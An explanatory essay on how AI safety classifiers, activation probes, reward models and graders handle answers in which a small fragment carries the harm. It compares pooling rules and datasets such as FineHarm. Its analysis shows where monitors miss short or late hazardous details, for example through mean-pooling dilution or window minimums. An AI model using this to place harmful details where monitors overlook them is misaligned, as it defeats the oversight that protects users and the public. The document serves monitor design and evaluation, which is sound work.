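# When a tiny fraction of an AI output carries all the harm: what classifiers, reward models and graders miss

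## What it means for a small part of an answer to carry the harm

A large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some answers could help a person hurt others, so the companies that run these models train them to decline certain requests and use other programs to check what users ask and what the models write. Most of these safeguards give a whole answer one verdict, safe or harmful. That works well enough when the entire text is dangerous, but it is less obviously suited to a long, useful answer with a single dangerous sentence.

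### The removal test

A *hazardous fragment* is a short part of an output, such as a sentence, whose removal would leave the output harmless. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on a program that checks AI answers, defines harmful content similarly, as "text whose presence renders a response unsafe".

The *harm share* of an output is the proportion of its tokens, words or sentences that are hazardous. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are hazardous, the harm share is 2%. The share depends somewhat on the unit. If those 20 tokens form one sentence out of 40, the share by sentences is 2.5%. It depends more on which tokens count as hazardous. If any textbook contains the whole sentence except for one three-token quantity, and only those three tokens count, the share is 0.3%. One can still measure harm share at least roughly, since *From Judgment to Interference*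 (2025) presents 29,000 prompt-answer pairs with a harm label on each token.

Three cases recur. A student asks about the history of compound X, and the answer covers its discovery, industrial uses and the laws on its sale, but one sentence gives step Y of its preparation. A programmer asks for a booking system and gets 400 lines of working code, one of which lets any visitor open other customers' records. A hospital asks a model to anonymize a patient's story, and the model deletes the name, address and date of birth but leaves in detail Z, an unusual job in a small town that would let any neighbour identify the patient.

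If the fault in a line of code is a missing check, deleting the line doesn't fix it, so the test should replace the line with a correct one. Two personal details may identify someone only in combination. Removing either one then makes the text safe, so the harm can't be traced to a single fragment. The test also doesn't measure how bad the harm is, and one may well object that a single detail is seldom enough to cause serious harm.

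An answer that is harmful throughout has a harm share near 100%, and no small deletion would make it safe. Such answers seem to be common in training data. Lenin and colleagues record the *onset* of each unsafe answer, the point where the harm begins, and in their first training set only 3,122 of 144,721 unsafe answers (2.2%) had any safe text before it. This figure is not an exact measure of harm share, because an answer can open with something harmful and then continue with harmless text. Harm can also build up over several conversations, none of which contains a passage worth removing. Detecting that harm requires a record of what a user has asked over days or weeks, because examining any one answer more closely would not reveal it.

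### The dispute over two bird flu papers

Scientists and officials had a similar argument, not involving AI, in 2011 and 2012. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether H5N1 bird flu, which people rarely catch but often die of, could become able to spread between mammals. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to advise on what to do. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication.

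The board's advice amounted to a removal test. According to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) from the US National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out "methodological and other details that could enable replication". Members of the board defended this advice in *Science* the following month, writing that it had been unanimous. They thought that publishing the result alone would provide most of the benefit, which was to warn the world, and that leaving out the methods would keep the risk down.

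The World Health Organization then convened 22 participants in Geneva, who reached the opposite view. Laboratories that track the virus needed the data, and nobody had a workable way to get the withheld parts to people with a legitimate use for them. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. This last objection applies to removal tests in general, because a cut makes a text harmless only if its readers cannot fill the gap. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints both the meeting's report and the board's defence.

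Both groups revised their papers, and the board met again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarifications. The majority now found the data "not immediately enabling", while the minority found Fouchier's "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that the benefits for disease surveillance would come soon. Practical problems also influenced the board. Ken Berns, a member, told Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", since no agency would take on passing the details to those who needed them. NIH endorsed the new advice on 20 April, as CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported, and *Nature* published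 Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

So the two camps disagreed about whether particular details were dangerous enough to withhold and whether withholding them was feasible. None of the board's reasons depended on how much of the manuscript those details took up.

### What each safeguard has to go on

A *guard model* is a separate language model that classifies a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. An input guard receives only the user's request, before the main model has written anything, so it can't detect harm that first appears in the answer. Lenin and colleagues imagine such a case, in which a harmless question about pesticides leads, several paragraphs into the answer, to instructions for making something. An output guard receives both the request and the answer, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question.

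Most output guards score an answer only after it is complete. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that processes the conversation once and uses its internal state at the answer's last token to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 categories of harm. HaloGuard 2.0 is a *streaming classifier*, which produces a new score after every token so that the operator can stop an answer midway.

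A guard that has access to the answer may still not use it. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of their guard on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. It had learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. Nearly every unsafe answer in its training data was unsafe from the first token, so the guard could score well without checking whether an answer that started safe later became unsafe. To fix this, they trained it again on matched pairs, in which about half of the unsafe answers began with a safe passage.

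A *probe* does a similar job. It is a small classifier that works on activations, the internal numbers the watched model already computes as it processes each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks were about as accurate as full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes. The study covers only prompts and leaves probes on answers to future work.

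A *reward model* comes in earlier, while developers are still training the main model. It takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns one number, and the training pushes the main model towards answers with higher numbers. Developers build it from pairs of answers to one prompt, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) explains. They adjust the scores until the gap between them predicts the choice. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that A is the chosen one is

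1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. In the usual design, which *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) sets out, the score comes from the model's internal state at the final token. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes reward models for finished outputs as treating the output as "a single unit". The mark of "chosen" is therefore a *whole-output label*: it attaches to the complete answer, and nothing in the training pair indicates which sentence earned it.

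*Refusal training* changes the main model itself, teaching it to decline requests judged harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes the traditional form as a binary decision, based on the prompt, to comply fully or refuse outright. The model makes this decision before there is an answer to inspect, so it can only guess whether the answer would contain a hazardous fragment. Yuan and colleagues also object that some questions in biology or cybersecurity are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in full detail, a difference that a decision about the question alone can't capture. They propose *safe-completion training*, which scores the safety and helpfulness of what the model writes.

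An *LLM grader* is a language model instructed to mark answers, usually against a list of criteria called a *rubric*. In their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model apply each topic's content policy and mark every answer 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, with no mark in between for borderline cases. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls such graders the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, and notes that researchers rarely test them beyond checking agreement with humans on simple benchmarks. Testing matters more here than elsewhere because a grader that overlooks hazardous fragments will hide the same failing in any system it marks.

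### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Guards and probes usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold* at which a score counts as "harmful". Any choice brings two kinds of error. The *false negative rate* is the proportion of harmful items that the detector passes as safe, and the *false positive rate* is the proportion of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

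Ovalle and colleagues tested their guard on 1,040 harmful and 3,298 safe answers. They set the threshold by a budget, allowing the guard to flag no more than a fixed percentage of the safe ones:

| Limit on false positive rate | Safe answers flagged, at most | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 164 | 969 | 71 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 329 | 1,014 | 26 | 2.5% |

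The looser limit catches 45 more harmful answers but raises up to 165 more false alarms. A public service gets even more false alarms for each harmful answer caught, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a million harmless answers produce 50,000 false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated requests.

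This is why a detector cannot just flag every suspicious detail. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard flagged "crack" where it meant a pastry, and also flagged "kill the lights". They also point out that harmful and legitimate answers on weapons or drugs share most of their vocabulary and differ in how specific and usable they are. A few words may be enough to make an answer harmful or legitimate.

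Overall error rates can also hide a failure to detect small harmful fragments. If 20 of the 1,000 harmful answers in a test set are harmful in only one sentence, a detector that misses all 20 and catches the rest has a false negative rate of 2%, which most people would call excellent. Lenin and colleagues give a similar warning about harmful answers that are only a few tokens long. These are rare in most test sets, so a guard can miss them with almost no effect on its average score.

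### Share of the text or share of the harm

In the 1,000-token answer, the fragment makes up 2% of the text but, by the removal test, accounts for all of the harm. A system that weights the fragment by its share of the harm should give the whole answer about as high a harm score as the fragment would get alone, however much harmless text surrounds it. If the system instead weights the fragment by its share of the text, the score should be close to that of the harmless remainder and drop further as the answer gets longer. A real system may fall anywhere between the two.

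The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a widely used family of guard models, counts an answer as safe only if it "does not contain any prohibited content", so one prohibited sentence makes an answer of any length unsafe. There is some reason to doubt that trained systems behave this way. Kramár and colleagues designed one of their probes around the single highest-scoring tokens because averaging can dilute a signal that occupies a small part of a long text, and *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that two language models adjusted their predictions in proportion to the amount of harmful content.

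Two kinds of experiment can separate the possibilities. An *insertion test* keeps the harmful text fixed and varies the harmless text around it, so any change in the verdict must come from the harmless text. A *minimal-edit test* changes only a few words that determine whether the answer is correct or safe. If the verdict stays the same, those words had too little influence. A detector can pass either test and fail the other. For example, one that flags everything on a sensitive topic will pass the insertion test however much padding is added, but fail the minimal-edit test because it still flags the answer without the dangerous sentence.

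## How token scores are combined into one verdict

A probe or a streaming classifier scores every token, but an operator has to decide about the whole answer. A *pooling rule* is the formula that turns the token scores into one verdict. The choice of rule matters a great deal for short fragments because, given identical token scores, one common rule flags an answer with a 2% harm share and another passes it. This follows from the formulas and can be shown without an experiment.

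### Keys on a chain

Researchers met the same problem in drug design in the 1990s. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and if it binds to a target protein, usually only one or a few of those shapes fit. A laboratory test shows that the molecule binds but not which shape was responsible. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, compared this to a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. Every staff member has a key that works, but they all hand over their whole key chains without saying which key it is, and the locksmith can't try the door.

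The field that grew out of this paper, *multiple-instance learning*, calls the key chain a bag and each key an instance. Maron and Lozano-Perez, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, give the usual definition: a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, and negative only if all of them are negative. If y_t is 1 for a positive item and 0 for a negative one, the label of a bag of n items is

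Y = max(y_1, …, y_n),

as Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) write in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. With AI answers, the bag is the answer, the items are its tokens, and the bag's label is the whole-output label. The Qwen3Guard policy, under which any prohibited content makes an answer unsafe, applies this definition to text. The fit is imperfect, since a number is rarely dangerous without the sentence around it.

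A "safe" label means that every token in the answer is safe, while a "harmful" label means only that at least one token is bad. Maron and Lozano-Perez point out that the ratio of negative to positive items in a positive bag (here, a harmful answer) can be arbitrarily high, which makes the problem harder than learning from ordinary noisy labels. If 2% of the tokens in a harmful answer are bad, copying the answer's label onto every token mislabels 98% of them. When Dietterich and colleagues tested algorithms for predicting which molecules smell of musk, those that ignored this difficulty did very poorly. The best algorithm, which tried to identify the molecular shape responsible for the smell, got 89% of its predictions right.

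### The rules

Let s_t be the score of token t in an answer of n tokens, positive for harmful and negative for harmless. The operator flags any answer whose pooled score is above zero.

The simplest rule is the *mean*:

(s_1 + … + s_n) / n.

If a proportion h of the tokens are harmful and score a, and the rest score b, the mean is ha + (1 − h)b, so the harmful tokens' weight in the verdict equals their share of the output. Researchers still use the mean. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as one option, and there it also shows how much each token contributed.

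An *attention-weighted mean* allows some tokens to count for more. The probe computes a second number q_t for each token and turns it into a weight,

w_t = e^(q_t) / (e^(q_1) + … + e^(q_n)),

so that the weights add up to 1. The pooled score is w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n. A probe that has learned to give harmful tokens a large q can let a short fragment outweigh a lot of other text, though every harmless token still takes a sliver of the weight. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also tested a *softmax* version, which sets q_t to s_t/φ instead of learning it separately. The number φ is called the temperature. At a very high temperature the rule becomes the plain mean, and as φ approaches zero it becomes the maximum.

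The *maximum* is just the highest token score, max(s_1, …, s_n). Adding harmless text can't lower it. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues extends the idea with several "heads", each of which scores all the tokens in its own way. It adds up the heads' maxima:

max_t s_t(1) + … + max_t s_t(H),

where s_t(k) is the score that head k gives to token t. Different heads can pick different tokens, so a fragment doesn't have to contain one token that excels on every count.

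Between the mean and the maximum lies the *highest rolling mean*. It averages the scores in every run of w consecutive tokens and keeps the best run:

max over i of (s_i + … + s_(i+w−1)) / w.

Text outside the window has no effect, but the other tokens inside it dilute the fragment as they would in a mean. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used 16, and Kramár and colleagues used 10, with attention weights inside the window.

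An *exponential moving average* replaces the sharp edge of the window with a gradual fade. After each token it updates a running score,

E_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1),

and the verdict is the highest value that E reaches. This suits a streaming classifier, which then has to store only one number between tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, average over 16-token windows while training their probe and switch to a moving average when it runs. Kramár and colleagues tested a moving average with α set to 0.5.

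The last rule asks for more than one suspicious window. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, take the K highest window means, m_1 to m_K, and average them:

(m_1 + … + m_K) / K.

The windows are 16 tokens long, and K is 8. This formula shapes the token scores during training, but a moving average again combines them once the probe is running. Papers in this literature often use one rule for training and another for running the probe, so the rule a paper emphasizes may not be the one that produces its verdicts.

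### One answer, seven verdicts

Take an answer of 1,000 tokens. A fragment of 20 tokens in a row scores +6 each and the other 980 tokens score −3 each. (Converted to probabilities, these scores are 99.8% and 4.7%.) The mean is

(20 × 6 + 980 × (−3)) / 1,000 = −2.82,

so the answer passes. The maximum is +6, as is the best 16-token window, and under either rule the operator flags it.

The table adds two variations: a fragment of only three tokens, such as a single quantity, and a harmless answer in which one token gets +6 by mistake. All these scores are invented. A pooled score above zero means the answer is flagged.

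| Pooling rule | 20 harmful tokens in a row | 3 harmful tokens in a row | 1 false spike, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.82 | −2.97 | −2.99 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 5 | −2.01 | −2.84 | −2.95 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 1 | +5.95 | +5.65 | +5.01 |
| Maximum | +6.00 | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +6.00 | +4.88 | +1.50 |
| Highest 16-token mean | +6.00 | −1.31 | −2.44 |
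| Mean of the 8 highest 16-token means | +5.72 | −1.31 | −2.44 |

With these scores, the mean crosses zero only when more than a third of the tokens are harmful. A 20-token harmful fragment would therefore get an answer flagged only if the whole answer were shorter than 60 tokens.

Lowering the threshold would work reliably only if harmless answers all had nearly the same mean score. In this example, a threshold of −2.9 would separate the wholly harmless answer, which scores −3, from the answer with the fragment, which scores −2.82. But the means of real harmless answers vary. If they vary by half a point from one subject to another, a shift of 0.18 is too small to distinguish from that variation, and in an answer ten times as long the shift is only 0.018.

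Learned weights help, but the gap in q they need grows with the length of the answer. For the 20 harmful tokens to carry a third of the total weight, their q has to exceed that of the harmless tokens by about 3.2 in a 1,000-token answer and about 7.8 in a 100,000-token answer. Because the gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, learned weights handle long answers much better than the mean does, but training on short texts doesn't particularly push a probe to learn the larger gap. The two softmax rows show how much the result depends on the temperature. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5, but their probe's scores have their own scale, so the table doesn't predict how it would behave.

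A window also can't detect harmful passages below a minimum size. Here a 16-token window must contain at least six harmful tokens to score above zero, so it misses the three-token fragment in an answer of any length. The eight-window rule gives nearly the same results as the single best window because the windows overlap heavily. A window ends at every token and neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one 20-token passage can supply all eight.

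### What the maximum costs

In the last column of the table, the maximum flags a harmless answer because of a single mistaken token, and longer answers contain more tokens that could be mistaken. If each harmless token has a chance f of a false spike, independently of the others, the chance that a harmless answer of n tokens contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 1 in 10,000, the operator falsely flags about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers, 63% of harmless 10,000-token answers and 99.995% of harmless 100,000-token answers. To keep false alarms at 1% for the longest group, f would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

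A rule with an attractive probabilistic justification fares even worse. The *noisy-or*, which Maron and Lozano-Perez used, treats each token's probability p_t as a separate chance of harm and computes the probability that at least one of them is real:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

If every harmless token gets a 4.7% probability of harm, as in the example, the combined probability passes 50% after 15 tokens. Over a page, it approaches 100%, even though each token's score is reasonable on its own.

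The independence assumption makes these figures too pessimistic. False spikes probably cluster, with dozens in a toxicology lecture and none in a cake recipe. At the same average rate per token, clustering means that fewer answers contain a spike. Developers can also set the threshold on whole conversations instead of tokens. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for a probe at the company Reflection AI, because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. Their probe flags a session if any labelled part of it crosses the threshold, but it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest about a million tokens. Taking the maximum score can therefore work over long texts, but only if false spikes are extremely rare, and a threshold high enough to make them rare will also miss more of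 the harmful fragments.

### How a label on the whole answer trains single tokens

The token scores in the example were given, but in practice a probe has to learn them, often from labels that apply only to whole answers. Training compares the pooled score with the label and adjusts each token's score according to its influence on the pooled score, so the pooling rule determines which tokens each label affects.

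*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) works out these influences for sound recordings, which might be labelled "bus" without a note of when the bus went by. Under the maximum, training corrects only the highest-scoring moment. It does so in the right direction, but the model learns nothing from other moments with the same sound. Under the mean, training corrects all moments equally. This is right for a recording without a bus, but if a bus is audible for two seconds out of ten, training wrongly raises the scores of the other eight seconds too. In the 1,000-token answer, 98% of the upward push from a "harmful" label would go to harmless tokens. Harmless answers that contain similar tokens push the other way, so the scores needn't end up wrong, but the signal is weak.

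Their experiment bore this out. They trained otherwise identical networks on about 50,000 ten-second clips of vehicle and warning sounds with whole-clip labels, then tested whether the networks could locate the sounds to the second. There were 4,360 one-second stretches to find. The network with the maximum missed 3,154 of them and raised 1,253 false alarms. The one with the mean missed only 2,246 but raised 3,758 false alarms. Wang and colleagues preferred a compromise, the *linear softmax*, which weights each probability by itself:

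(p_1² + … + p_n²) / (p_1 + … + p_n).

When the label is positive, this pooling method raises the probabilities of moments that score more than half the pooled value and lowers the rest, which is desirable if the sound is brief. It missed 2,528 stretches and produced 2,187 false alarms.

With attention, when a recording contains no bus, training can satisfy the label by moving weight away from high-scoring moments instead of lowering their scores. Wang and colleagues show a network that correctly classified a clip of speech and bicycle noise as containing no bus, even though its scores for several individual seconds still indicated one. A correct verdict on an answer is therefore weak evidence that a probe's token scores are right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) raises similar concerns about reward models that have to judge the steps of a solution from its outcome alone. It warns that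 the maximum gives all the credit to one item and can make training unstable, and that attention weights can settle on degenerate solutions.

Streaming adds a difficulty of its own, because the classifier has to score an answer before the harm appears. Cunningham and colleagues had labels for whole exchanges (a user's prompt together with the model's answer) and needed a score at every token. The obvious method is to apply the exchange's label at each position and use ordinary *cross-entropy*, a loss that equals −log p when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) when it is "safe", where p is the predicted probability of harm. Now imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. At each token of the opening, the average loss over the pair is

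−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = ½. The probe learns to rate a perfectly harmless opening as 50% likely to be harmful. As a forecast of how the exchange will end, that is accurate. As a verdict on what the model has written so far it is wrong, and a streaming classifier needs the verdict.

Their remedy is a *softmax-weighted loss*. They first smooth the scores over 16 tokens, and then give the loss at each position t a weight that depends on the smoothed score z_t:

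w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z_j/τ) over all positions j),

loss = sum of w_t × (cross-entropy at position t).

The temperature τ is set to 1. A position that the probe scores as harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty, as long as it gives a high score somewhere later.

Suppose both losses are applied, without smoothing, to the 1,000-token answer with its correct label, "harmful". Plain cross-entropy averages 2.99 per token, nearly all of it from the 980 harmless tokens, and training would push their scores up. With the softmax weights, the 20 harmful tokens carry 99.4% of the weight and the loss is 0.02, so training would barely change the scores. The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If one token in a harmless 1,000-token answer scores +6, the plain cross-entropy loss is only 0.05, but the weighted loss is 5.35 because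 that token has 89% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues wanted this heavy penalty because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

The loss resembles the softmax rule of McKenzie and colleagues, but it uses the weights to combine the losses of many separate predictions rather than to combine scores into one prediction. It is partly circular because the probe's own scores determine which tokens the label trains it on. If the probe initially gives high scores to the wrong tokens in a harmful answer, training on the label reinforces those scores until harmless answers with the same tokens correct them.

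Labeling smaller pieces of a conversation reduces the guesswork about where the harm is. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. They then applied a version of the softmax-weighted loss within each chunk. Probes trained on chunk labels located harm better than probes trained on one label per conversation in all three comparisons, but conversation labels worked better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. Chunk labels still don't identify which words matter, such as a single hazardous quantity in a paragraph.

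### Dilution against false spikes

Kramár et al. and He et al. reach nearly opposite conclusions about how to combine token scores. Kramár et al. were worried about dilution, so they replaced the softmax in attention probes with a hard maximum. He et al. argue that both the softmax and the hard maximum let a few salient tokens dominate, so a biologist's legitimate question gets flagged because it names a pathogen. They want several windows to support a verdict.

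The two groups disagree partly because they had texts of different lengths in mind. The long prompts that Kramár and colleagues tested average more than 900,000 tokens, while the exchanges about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that He and colleagues studied average about 3,000. With the scores from the example, a 20-token fragment raises the mean of a 3,000-token text by 0.06 and that of a 900,000-token text by 0.0002. Dilution therefore weakens the mean for the shorter text but makes it useless for the longer one. Length also makes the maximum less reliable. Some of the hard-maximum probes that Kramár and colleagues tested caught every harmful request in long prompts but also flagged a large part of the harmless ones. As a compromise between the mean and the maximum, the probe they selected for further work takes the highest of many short rolling means.

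He and colleagues also add a penalty that grows when the windows a probe treats as evidence have very unequal scores. They apply it only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful exchange may legitimately contain separate peaks, such as a request and a later elaboration. When they applied it to harmful exchanges too, it tended to suppress real signals. They acknowledge that harmless text could dilute the evidence their method looks for.

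Cunningham and colleagues defend their smoothing on the grounds that in truly harmful content "we expect to observe consistent evidence of harm". This seems right for an answer that explains a dangerous procedure over several paragraphs, but it may well be wrong for an answer whose only hazardous part is a three-token quantity. No pooling rule can distinguish a harmful three-token fragment from a three-token false alarm with the same scores, because the inputs to the formula are identical. A better rule can change whether missed harm or false alarms are more common, but reducing both requires better token scores.

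The right rule also depends on what the label means. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a mistake could do serious damage. The rules that used every token (mean, softmax and attention) did best, which they suggest is because the stakes often depend on the entire conversation. Taking the maximum score did nearly as well on one medical dataset, where specific words may have decided the label. A rule that dilutes a hazardous fragment can therefore be a sensible choice when the label depends on the whole conversation, but a team that picks its rule by average performance on such a task may end up with one poorly suited to detecting fragments.

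### What the arithmetic leaves out

In a language model, the activations at each token also depend on the tokens before it, but the worked example treats each token's score as fixed. A harmless sentence that follows a dangerous one may therefore score high too. The dangerous sentence would then raise the scores of more tokens than it contains, and even a mean might catch it. Alfano and colleagues deliberately build in this dependence on earlier tokens, with a probe that carries a memory from token to token.

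This dependence on earlier text can also make harm harder to detect. If the preceding text presents the subject as a safety lecture, the fragment may score lower than it would alone. The maximum would then fall too, even without averaging. Harmless text therefore leaves the maximum unaffected only when it doesn't change the fragment's own score.

Many guards and reward models don't pool token scores, and instead take their verdict from the internal state at the final token. This can work even when that token is harmless, as in the example, where the last of the 1,000 tokens scores −3. By then the model has read the whole answer and can carry what it found forward to the end, but it has to be trained to do so. Among the probes McKenzie and colleagues tested, the one that used only the last token consistently performed poorly, perhaps because the monitored model's training hadn't taught it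 to collect evidence of high stakes at that position.

Averaging does not have to dilute a harmful fragment if it happens before scoring. Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely a bad" way to combine the scores of separate items, but add that it could succeed at combining *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the items. Suppose one of those numbers is 1 for hazardous tokens and exactly 0 for all others. Its average over the 1,000-token answer is 0.02, and a classifier applied to the average can learn to treat anything above 0.01 as harmful. Ilse and colleagues also cite a theorem that any score that ignores the order of the items, including one that reacts to a single item, can be written as g(f(x_1) + … + f(x_n)) for suitable functions f and g. But if the number is only close to 0 for harmless tokens, the noise from thousands of them can hide the fragment again. If the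 classifier is linear, as in many probes, averaging the embeddings first gives exactly the same result as averaging the scores.

A language model that reads an entire answer is far more flexible than any of these formulas and could in principle react to one sentence in a thousand. But training doesn't always teach it to do so, as the first version of HaloGuard showed.

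## How much of a harmful answer is labelled harmful in the data

A model can learn to react to one harmful sentence in a thousand only if its training data include answers in which so little of the text is harmful, and a test can show whether the model has learned this only if the test set includes such answers too. Few datasets let anyone check whether they do. Most have a single label per answer, and the newer ones that label parts of an answer mostly record where the harm starts, not how much of the answer is harmful.

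### FineHarm

The main exception is FineHarm, the dataset of 29,000 prompt-answer pairs in *From Judgment to Interference*. The researchers started with about 43,600 answers that each already had a label for the whole output. Some of the harmful answers came from a model modified to answer requests that most models refuse. A language model then split each answer into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. Finally, the researchers used software to identify the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence, and counted all of those words as harmful.

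| Answers | Number | Sentences marked harmful | Words marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmful prompt | 12,677 | 46.0% | 32.8% |
| Harmful, after a harmless prompt | 160 | 40.0% | 27.1% |
| Harmless | 16,245 | none | none |

The answers in the first row average 21 sentences, about ten of them harmful. That is well short of harmful throughout, but far above a harm share of 2%. The gap between 46.0% and 32.8% probably has more to do with grammar than with harm. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, the software marked roughly 71% of their words and skipped words like "of" and "the".

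These are averages, and the paper doesn't give the distribution. An average of 46% could come from answers that are all close to 46% or from a mixture of wholly harmful answers and answers with one bad sentence. At least some answers are mostly harmless, since one published example answers four requests at once, with sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean and an omelette recipe alongside the harmful passage. Answers like the student's history of compound X, where a harmless question leads to a harmful detail, are scarce, as only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers followed a harmless prompt.

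The researchers' filtering may also have removed the most relevant cases. They kept a harmful answer only if the model had marked at least one of its sentences, and a harmless answer only if the model had marked none. The final dataset lacks about 1,200 of the 14,064 harmful answers and about 13,300 (45%) of the 29,564 harmless ones. Many of those 13,300 were probably false alarms, because the instructions told the model to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones. But the filter would also have deleted an answer that passed as harmless overall despite one hazardous sentence.

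Even in the answers that remain, the labels can't isolate a single decisive detail. In a sentence that says to put amount Z of compound X in a glass flask, "glass" and "flask" get the same label as X. The paper doesn't list numbers among its content words, so Z may get no label at all, even though it could be the only part a reader couldn't find elsewhere. The sentence labels have a similar problem, since the instructions' example of a harmful sentence only announces that detailed steps will follow.

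The researchers tried something closer to a removal test by asking a language model to delete as few words as possible until an answer became harmless, then treating the deleted words as the harmful ones. They also tried marking the words to which a safety-trained model gave a much lower probability than an unrestricted model did. When they inspected the results by hand, neither method looked reliable. Monitors trained on the part-of-speech labels also scored higher than monitors trained on the alternatives, but the scores measured how well the monitors judged whole answers, so they don't show which method found the right words.

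### Why harm shows early in common test sets

The monitor built on FineHarm is a streaming classifier that stops an answer once it has classified a set number of tokens as harmful (four, in the main results). Its macro F1 score ranged from 0.956 to 0.979, depending on the monitor's size. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the proportion of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall, the proportion of harmful answers that are flagged. Macro F1 averages this with the corresponding score for harmless answers. The monitor did about as well as detectors that read the whole answer, but needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens on average. It caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of their tokens.

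The data make this useful result easier to get. Across the dataset, harmful words are about equally common in every part of an answer. If a third of the words are harmful, a stretch of 12 words contains four of them on average, so a monitor that stops an answer at the fourth harmful word usually reaches that count quickly. When the only harmful sentence comes at the end, the monitor has no harmful words to count until then. If that sentence contains just three, the monitor can't stop the answer unless it also mislabels a harmless word as harmful.

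*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) studied classifiers trained only on complete answers. The researchers collected 41,944 answers from seven openly available models. A language model judged whether each answer complied with a malicious request and labelled 1,535 (3.7%) harmful. Two people checked 1,050 answers and agreed with its labels on 95% and 93% of them.

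Mishra and colleagues then gave five classifiers the first 10% of each answer, the first 20%, and so on. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing on these data would score about 0.04. Given 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer scores, and for four of the five, most of the gain came in the first 10%.

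From the prompt alone, those four already reached between 55% and 72% of their full-answer scores. The fifth, Llama Guard, was close to random without the answer, at 0.05, but rose to about 0.78 with 30% of it and 0.885 with all of it. The label records whether the model complied with a malicious request, and the first words of an answer usually reveal this, so a classifier can often predict the label before any dangerous information appears.

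Both results are good news for an operator who wants to stop harmful answers early. But they also mean that a detector could ignore the last two-thirds of every answer and lose little on a test like this, so a high score is weak evidence that it would notice one late detail. The remaining 5–15% of the score may depend partly on such details or may come from ambiguous answers, and it's impossible to tell which from whole-output labels. The test sets may well be realistic, with most harmful answers recognizable from the start. Late details would then be rare, but detectors would be no better at catching them.

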